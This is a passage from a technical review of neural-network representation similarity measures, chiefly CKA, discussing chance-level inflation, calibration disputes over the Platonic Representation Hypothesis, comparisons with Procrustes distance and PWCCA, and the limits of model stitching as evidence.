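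For images, the rank correlation between this measure and the similarity of the pretrained and fine-tuned models was 0.80 with ordinary CKA and 0.90 with the correction. For text, it was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the correction. Ordinary CKA thus tended to rank the text models in the wrong order. Each test covered only four kinds of data, although the researchers repeated the fine-tuning ten times. The result is a reason not to use ordinary CKA to judge which of several fine-tuned models has changed most.

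If two early layers both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, they represent the images alike, and their high score under ordinary CKA is correct. Subtracting the input similarities is appropriate when the claim is that training made the layers alike. Even then, the subtraction can remove too much, because training may have taught both networks to preserve some of the pixel arrangement.

Subtracting pixel similarities also can't separate features that occur together, such as hair and eyes in photographs of faces. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment that addressed this problem with synthetic images, which produced the same representations as the originals in one network but lacked the usual combinations of features. The similarity to a second network dropped drastically, so the original score had partly reflected which features occur together.

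### Picking the best pair of layers

Many studies compute CKA for every pair of layers in two models and report only the highest score. The more pairs there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores high by chance. Deeper models therefore tend to look more similar even if nothing else changes. They are often wider too, which also raises the score.

This problem has led to a dispute about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that different models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if one processes images and the other text. One piece of evidence was that the highest similarity between the layers of a vision model and a language model rises with the language model's capability.

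*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests this evidence by calibrating the highest score. The researchers shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, then recompute the whole grid and take its highest value. They repeat this several hundred times and set the threshold τ at about the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. The calibrated score is (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, an observed maximum of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

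With random layers, the highest uncalibrated score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this rise, but calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum did not fully remove it.

They then applied the method to 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly the highest score in the grid correlated with the language model's capability.

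| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs of models remained significantly more similar than chance, so the dispute is only about whether similarity grows. The paper concludes that more capable models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but it finds little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. It also reports that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel was close to 1.0 before calibration, even though for most pairs of models this was no higher than expected by chance.

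Shi and colleagues reply in an October 2026 preprint that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA varies across layers because their participation ratios differ. The threshold for the maximum tends to lie near the highest chance level in the grid, which may belong to a different pair of layers than the highest observed score.

In a hypothetical example, the best-matching layers of a larger model are more similar than those of a smaller model, and the chance level is the same for both pairs. But another layer in the larger model has a very high chance level.

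| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest observed score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level of that pair of layers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level in the grid | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Score calibrated with the pair's own chance level | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Score calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Calibrating with the highest chance level makes the larger model look less similar than the smaller one. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. Its trend could therefore remain after calibration while CKA's disappears, even if both trends were equally real.

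Shi and colleagues tested their argument on four families of language models, again paired with 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
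| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

As the researchers expected, the thresholds followed the highest chance level in the grid. After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the observed scores grew faster than the threshold. But when the researchers compared layers at a fixed depth, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

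One of their own results weakens this explanation. For LLaMA-1, they calibrated each pair of layers with its own chance level before taking the maximum. They had predicted the trend would keep its sign, but it reversed to −0.88. Subtracting the wrong pair's chance level therefore can't be the only reason for the reversal. The trend may depend on which layers one compares. With only three LLaMA-1 and three OpenLLaMA models, no trend within either family can be statistically significant.

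The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, and by Shi and colleagues' formula, shuffled scores with 1,024 inputs typically differ from zero by only about 0.001. Calibration should therefore hardly affect it. In Shi and colleagues' four model families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06, but in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. That paper computes one correlation across all its model families, while Shi and colleagues measure trends within families, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large difference.

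Even the trends at a fixed depth depend on how researchers prepare the activations. The usual procedure clips extreme values and then scales each input's activations to the same length. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the model was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without the clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme activations can determine whether similarity to vision models appears to rise or fall with model size.

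There is strong evidence against comparing uncorrected maximum scores between models of different sizes, but much weaker evidence on whether the overall arrangements converge. These tests also compare language models with vision models, so they don't directly contradict findings about two image networks or two language models, which need their own checks.

### Which published results need rechecking

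The next table shows how much similarity could arise by chance in several studies. For every study, it gives the score for two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent neurons, regardless of the network's actual width. Chance levels in real networks are often much lower, because their layers' activations vary along fewer directions.

| Comparison | Rows per matrix | CKA of unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
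| *The System Prompt Illusion*, for a query of 50 tokens | 50 | 0.99 |
| *Convergence Without Understanding*, hard problems | 201 | 0.95 |
| Potter and colleagues, questions about misconceptions | 817 | 0.83 |
| Radwan, film-review sentences | 5,000 | 0.45 |
| Raghu and colleagues, vision transformers | 10,240 | 0.29 |
| Kornblith and colleagues, translation encoders | 75,804 | 0.05 |

The safest finding is that layers match by position across seeds. Chance similarity can't produce a bright diagonal, and the result holds after Cui and colleagues' correction. Nguyen and colleagues' estimator avoids the inflation from having few inputs, so chance doesn't explain the blocks in their large networks. Inflation also can't explain why these blocks score so low between seeds.

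The finding that early layers agree more than late ones is less certain, because early layers keep more of the similarity structure of the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower scores with untrained networks, which suggests that much of the early agreement is learned. But ordinary CKA may overstate the difference between early and late layers, and researchers should measure it again with the input similarities removed.

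With 10,240 images, the Gaussian chance level is limited to 0.09 for a layer with 1,024 values per image. A vision transformer layer that keeps separate values for every patch has many more values per image, so the choice of estimator matters more than the number of images. Chance is unlikely to explain the uniform heatmaps for either kind of layer, because removing the skip connections from one block split the heatmap without changing the width of the layers.

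The comparison of 64 vision models is also fairly safe from chance similarity, since it uses one representation per image from each model. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a collection the size of ImageNet. This finding supports results from large collections more than results from small ones. The claim that early layers of vision transformers and convolutional networks are partly alike still needs the input correction.

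Radwan's high scores for six language models are already calibrated, so having too few inputs doesn't explain them. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models trained separately in different languages includes a shuffled control. In the 2020 comparison of ten language models, each word has its own row, so chance similarity is less of a concern, but the stripes in the heatmaps may still come from shared inputs.

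The low scores that Kotama and colleagues found between RWKV and Pythia can't come from inflation either. But they are so low that only a shuffled control could show whether they exceed chance.

Potter and colleagues' scores need checking against shuffled prompts, because their models differ greatly in size and probably also in how high they would score by chance. Gu and colleagues' scores for two sizes of Llama 2 need the same check, as they come from only 164 programming problems. The bright diagonal in their heatmap is probably real, but the scores may be much too high.

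*Convergence Without Understanding* needs the most careful check, since even untrained models had high similarity scores on its problems. Its groups of hard and easy problems are similar in size, but their chance levels of similarity could differ if the models' activations vary in fewer directions on one group. Debiased scores for both groups would show whether models really are more similar on hard problems.

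*The System Prompt Illusion* also needs a shuffled control. It compares each model with itself, so some real similarity is likely, but without that control its high scores don't show how much of the tokens' arrangement stays the same under the instructions.

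## CKA tested against behaviour and other measures

A CKA score well above chance doesn't show whether two layers are equally useful to their networks. Language models can give different answers to problems they represent similarly, and researchers have trained networks towards chosen CKA heatmaps with little loss of accuracy. A more systematic check is to collect many representations, measure how differently they behave, and see whether CKA is lower where behaviour differs more. The same check applies to other similarity measures.

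### Deleting principal components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt set two requirements for a measure. It should change when a representation loses something that affects what a network can do, and it should stay nearly the same when a change makes no such difference. They compared CKA with variants of CCA and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure of how closely one can rotate one representation onto another:

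distance = min_Q ‖Y − XQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues first center both representations and scale them to a Frobenius norm of 1, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. Like CKA, it is then unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but it gives small components more weight than CKA does. Suppose a layer's first component holds 50% of the variance and fifty others hold 1% each. If we delete the fifty small components, CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.99, while the Procrustes distance is 0.59.

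Ding and colleagues tried this on the last layer of BERT-base. They deleted principal components, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences. They counted the change as detectable once the altered layer's dissimilarity to the original exceeded the average dissimilarity between copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Before any deletion, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

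| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of 768 components were left, when the classifier had already lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. A layer can therefore lose a lot of usable information in fine-tuning and still have a higher CKA with its earlier version than two seeds have with each other.

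The ranking reverses when the seed changes and nothing is deleted. CKA is then the least affected and PWCCA the most, as the earlier comparison of BERT seeds showed. The Procrustes distance falls in between. It distinguishes layers only when they are four or five apart, while CKA can distinguish layers three apart.

### Rank correlations with accuracy

These first tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark from measured behaviour. In each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded the gap in accuracy from the reference and the dissimilarity to it under each measure. The table gives the rank correlation between these two numbers, which is 1 if a measure ranks the representations in the same order as the accuracy gap does.

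| What varies | Accuracy measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Classifier on question answering | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Classifier on sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Classifier on sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Model on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
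| Both training seeds, smaller BERT | Model on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds, smaller BERT | Model on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Classifier on CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Classifier on house numbers | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Model on corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were images.

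As in the simpler tests, CKA does best when the layer varies and worst when components are missing. The misleading sentence pairs come from HANS, a dataset used to detect models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by the words the two sentences share. Copies of BERT with different fine-tuning seeds are about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences in accuracy from representations of ordinary sentences alone. Some of the variation between seeds therefore matters for behaviour, and CKA detects less of it than the other two measures.

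In the other tests on unusual data, no measure predicted accuracy well. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those tests. Even so, high CKA between two seeds is poor evidence that the networks will be equally accurate on corrupted photographs or unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

Ding and colleagues recommended the Procrustes distance because it was seldom far behind the best measure. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated two of the tests on ResNet-18 networks and small vision transformers, each trained on three image datasets, and got less consistent results. When seed and layer varied, CKA's correlation with classifier accuracy was 0.86 to 0.99. The Procrustes distance never did better, and in one case its correlation was not significant. When components were missing, CKA did at least as well as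 the Procrustes distance on the ResNets but worse on the transformers.

The difference may arise because Balogh and Jelasity's formula centers the activations but doesn't rescale them, so a layer with small activations can seem close to many others.

### Six tests of 24 measures

*ReSi* is a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in how they prepare the activations but often gave quite different results.

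Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their seed, and check whether models rated less similar also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests use groups of five models, each group trained differently, and check whether models are rated most similar to others in their group. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the training data gives away the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training examples. The last test checks whether layers of one network are rated less similar the further apart they are. The other five tests use only the last hidden layer.

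The table compares CKA with the Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap, for BERT on film-review sentiment and a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The middle three rows show how well the scores separate the groups, and the other rows show rank correlations. The best possible value in every row is 1.

| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: neighbour overlap | ResNet: CKA | ResNet: Procrustes | ResNet: neighbour overlap |
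|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training examples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

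No measure did best throughout. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while neighbour overlap ranked first for images. CKA's first place for language shows only that the other measures did worse. In the BERT example, CKA was unrelated to differences in accuracy and separated the shortcut groups poorly.

CKA's perfect score on shortcuts in the ResNet is more encouraging, because it shows that CKA can distinguish networks that rely on different features. But *ReSi* makes this easier than usual by adding random shortcuts to the probe images, so that the shortcuts no longer correlate with the class. In ordinary photographs, features such as hair and eyes still occur together, so CKA may miss the difference between a network that relies on one and a network that relies on the other.

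### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests more directly whether two layers are interchangeable. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and two groups developed it independently in 2021 as a way to compare representations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two trained networks and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the layers of the first network up to a chosen point, and the layers of the second network after the corresponding point.
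3. Put a small map between them, usually a linear one. In a convolutional network, the same map applies at every position of the image.
4. Train only this map, then measure how well the combined network does the task.

The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the second network on its own.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together copies of each of three convolutional architectures, trained from different seeds. One architecture was the small network from Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. For a 20-layer ResNet, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals when joined at most layers. Wider versions did better, which agrees with the effect of width on CKA.

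Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, got similar results with more architectures, including a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. They also found several cases where stitching works even though CKA is low.

| Networks | CKA | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seeds | Varies, can be near 0 | Error rises by at most about 3 percentage points |
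| ResNet-18 trained with labels and with SimCLR | 0.35–0.9, depending on the layer | Error rises by at most about 3 points |
| ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images | As low as 0 | Layers trained on more images improve the other network |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of and twice the standard width | 0.7–0.9 | Layers from wider networks improve narrower ones |

Bansal and colleagues refer to the block structure in Nguyen and colleagues' large networks for the value near 0 in the first row. The 164-layer ResNets that Bansal and colleagues used are as deep as some of those networks and could be stitched at every point tested.

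The other rows also show that stitching results depend on which network comes first. CKA gives the same score either way, so it can't show that one representation is better than the other. Bansal and colleagues attribute the low CKA scores partly to activity that the task doesn't need, such as random noise, which a stitching map can ignore.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself at one layer using a map that started as the identity, then trained the map to reduce CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. By comparison, when they stitched ResNets from different seeds, the map's output had an average CKA of 0.92 with the activations it replaced.

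CKA can also fall without such a penalty. In the small convolutional network, Csiszárik and colleagues started with the map that best reproduced the second network's activations, then trained it on the task. The combined network improved, while CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's activations fell.

They also limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Maps trained on the task were more accurate than maps of the same size built from the directions with the most variance. A direction's variance is therefore an imperfect guide to its usefulness, although CKA weights directions by their variance.

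### Stitching without shared features

A stitching map trained on the task can succeed even if the two networks have little in common. The map only has to send images of each class to a region that the later layers assign to that class, without reproducing the activations those layers normally receive.

Bansal and colleagues guarded against this by using simple maps and checking them on an untrained network. The untrained network's later layers gave a high penalty, but its early layers could be stitched to a trained network with little loss. Successful stitching at an early layer, like a high CKA score there, is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

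Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching in small ResNets could give high accuracy between layers at very different depths, as long as the layer from the first network came later than the one it replaced. They suspected that the stitching maps were producing different representations that happened to give similar results.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this suspicion by training a detector for each layer to tell a network's usual activations from unusual ones, then applying it to the output of the stitching maps. In most cases the detector could separate this output from the usual activations almost completely, although the combined networks classified images well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a map that left the activations unchanged.

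Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data into image classifiers, and even replaced the first network's representations with clustered random noise. The noise contains no edges, shapes or textures, so the classifier's later layers can't have been using the features they learned to use. Presumably the clusters are enough for classification because each one corresponds to a class.

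*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why this is possible. It shows that training the map with the usual classification loss minimises the label information that a restricted set of predictors can extract from the second representation but not from the first. Noise that identifies the class has all the label information a classifier needs.

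Stitching is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If even a map trained on the task can't connect two layers, the first layer probably lacks something that the second network needs, and Balogh and Jelasity accept stitching as this kind of evidence. But when stitching succeeds despite low CKA, the two layers may still represent the images very differently, so the low score might be a correct measure of the features and misleading only about accuracy.

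Stricter ways to fit the map reduce the problem. In direct matching, researchers choose the map that best reproduces the second network's activations, without using the labels. Csiszárik and colleagues found that this worked at nearly every layer of the small convolutional network but made accuracy collapse at several layers elsewhere. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the map so that activations in the following layers, up to the last hidden one, match the original network's.

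CKA and stitching are also related mathematically. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, to derive a bound on the error after stitching. Under the paper's assumptions, high alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but low alignment doesn't imply a bad one. The cases in Bansal and colleagues' table are consistent with this.

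### Layer position and depth under other measures

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the layer-matching test with ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each measure matched a layer to the one at the same position in another copy of the network.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Direct matching, scored by error in the activations | 92.5% | 25.2% |
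| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Stitching map trained on the task | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Even within a single network, when layers were compared using maps trained on the task, a layer was its own best match in only 64% of cases in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers. If nearly every pair of layers can be stitched with almost full accuracy, tiny differences in accuracy decide which pair ranks highest. Successful stitching at matching positions therefore can't confirm that layers match by position.

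Direct matching confirms CKA's layer matches for the ResNets. The two measures are not fully independent, because both give the most weight to errors along high-variance directions, but direct matching uses a different calculation and finds almost as many correct layers. For the vision transformers, both measures support at most a rough match. Rahamim and Belinkov reported 75% to 78% for transformers pretrained on ImageNet, so precise matching may depend on how the models were trained.

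Balogh and Jelasity take the sharp drop from ResNets to transformers as further evidence for Raghu and colleagues' finding that the layers of a vision transformer are unusually uniform, since similar layers are hard to tell apart. Direct matching shows the same drop, so CKA is not the only evidence for the finding.

Stitching gives less support to the claim that seeds differ more in later layers. Copies can be stitched at every depth, and Csiszárik and colleagues report the worst result at the first convolutional layer of the 20-layer ResNet, where the combined network kept 80% of the original accuracy. This doesn't refute the claim, because a map trained on the task is easier to find in later layers, which separate the classes better. The alignment distances between BERT seeds, which rise with depth, are better evidence than either result.

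Stitching gives stronger evidence when networks differ in more than their seed. Bansal and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 networks only to distinguish animals from objects, and others with 10% or 50% of the labels randomised. They then stitched layers from these networks into a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Layers up to about the middle worked almost as well as that network's own, but later layers did worse. When all the labels were random, even the first half did worse. Failed stitching is more reliable evidence than successful stitching, so late layers do depend more on the training task.

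In language models, successfully stitching two layers together is weak evidence that they sit at similar relative depths. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) joined Pythia models of different sizes and found that middle layers of one could connect to several parts of another, including very early layers. For example, the first 16 layers of the 410-million-parameter model could feed into the 1.4-billion-parameter model from its third layer on. Connections to later layers worked less well, which the paper attributes to those layers' focus on predicting the next token.

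### Recurrent networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

Two architectures can also have different representations and still solve a task in much the same way. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks. The networks covered four architectures and two activation functions (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output), and varied in size, training settings and seed. Networks with the same architecture tended to group together under both SVCCA and CKA.

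Maheswaranathan and colleagues then looked for fixed points, states that a network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. In one task, a network had to remember the last value, +1 or −1, it received on each of three channels. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable fixed points, from which the network moved towards a nearby corner. The researchers recorded which fixed points led to which others, and the resulting graphs were very similar across architectures.

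Both findings can be true, as a simple example shows. If one network's eight memories are the corners of a cube, and another's are the corners of the same cube stretched to three times its length in one direction, CKA between the two sets of points is only 0.70, even though both networks store the same three values and the same input moves them from one corner to another.

Results on the other tasks were similar, with some exceptions. Networks trained to produce a wave of a given frequency all oscillated around a fixed point. Networks trained to add up a noisy signal all used a nearly continuous line of fixed points. However, the simplest architecture stored the total along one direction, while the others spread it over several. The structure of these fixed points also differed between activation functions. In this task, a trained and an untrained network could even be more similar under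 SVCCA than two trained networks with different activation functions.

The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers left out the few networks in the memory task that had an unusual number. A graph of fixed points also omits much of what a network does as it moves between them.

SVCCA also found the differences between architectures, so they are not an artefact of CKA. But these results show that a difference in geometry doesn't establish that two networks solve a task differently. The same caution applies to vision transformers and ResNets, which process each image in a single pass and so have no comparable fixed points to examine. Better evidence that they process images differently comes from Raghu and colleagues' work on attention distances and receptive fields.
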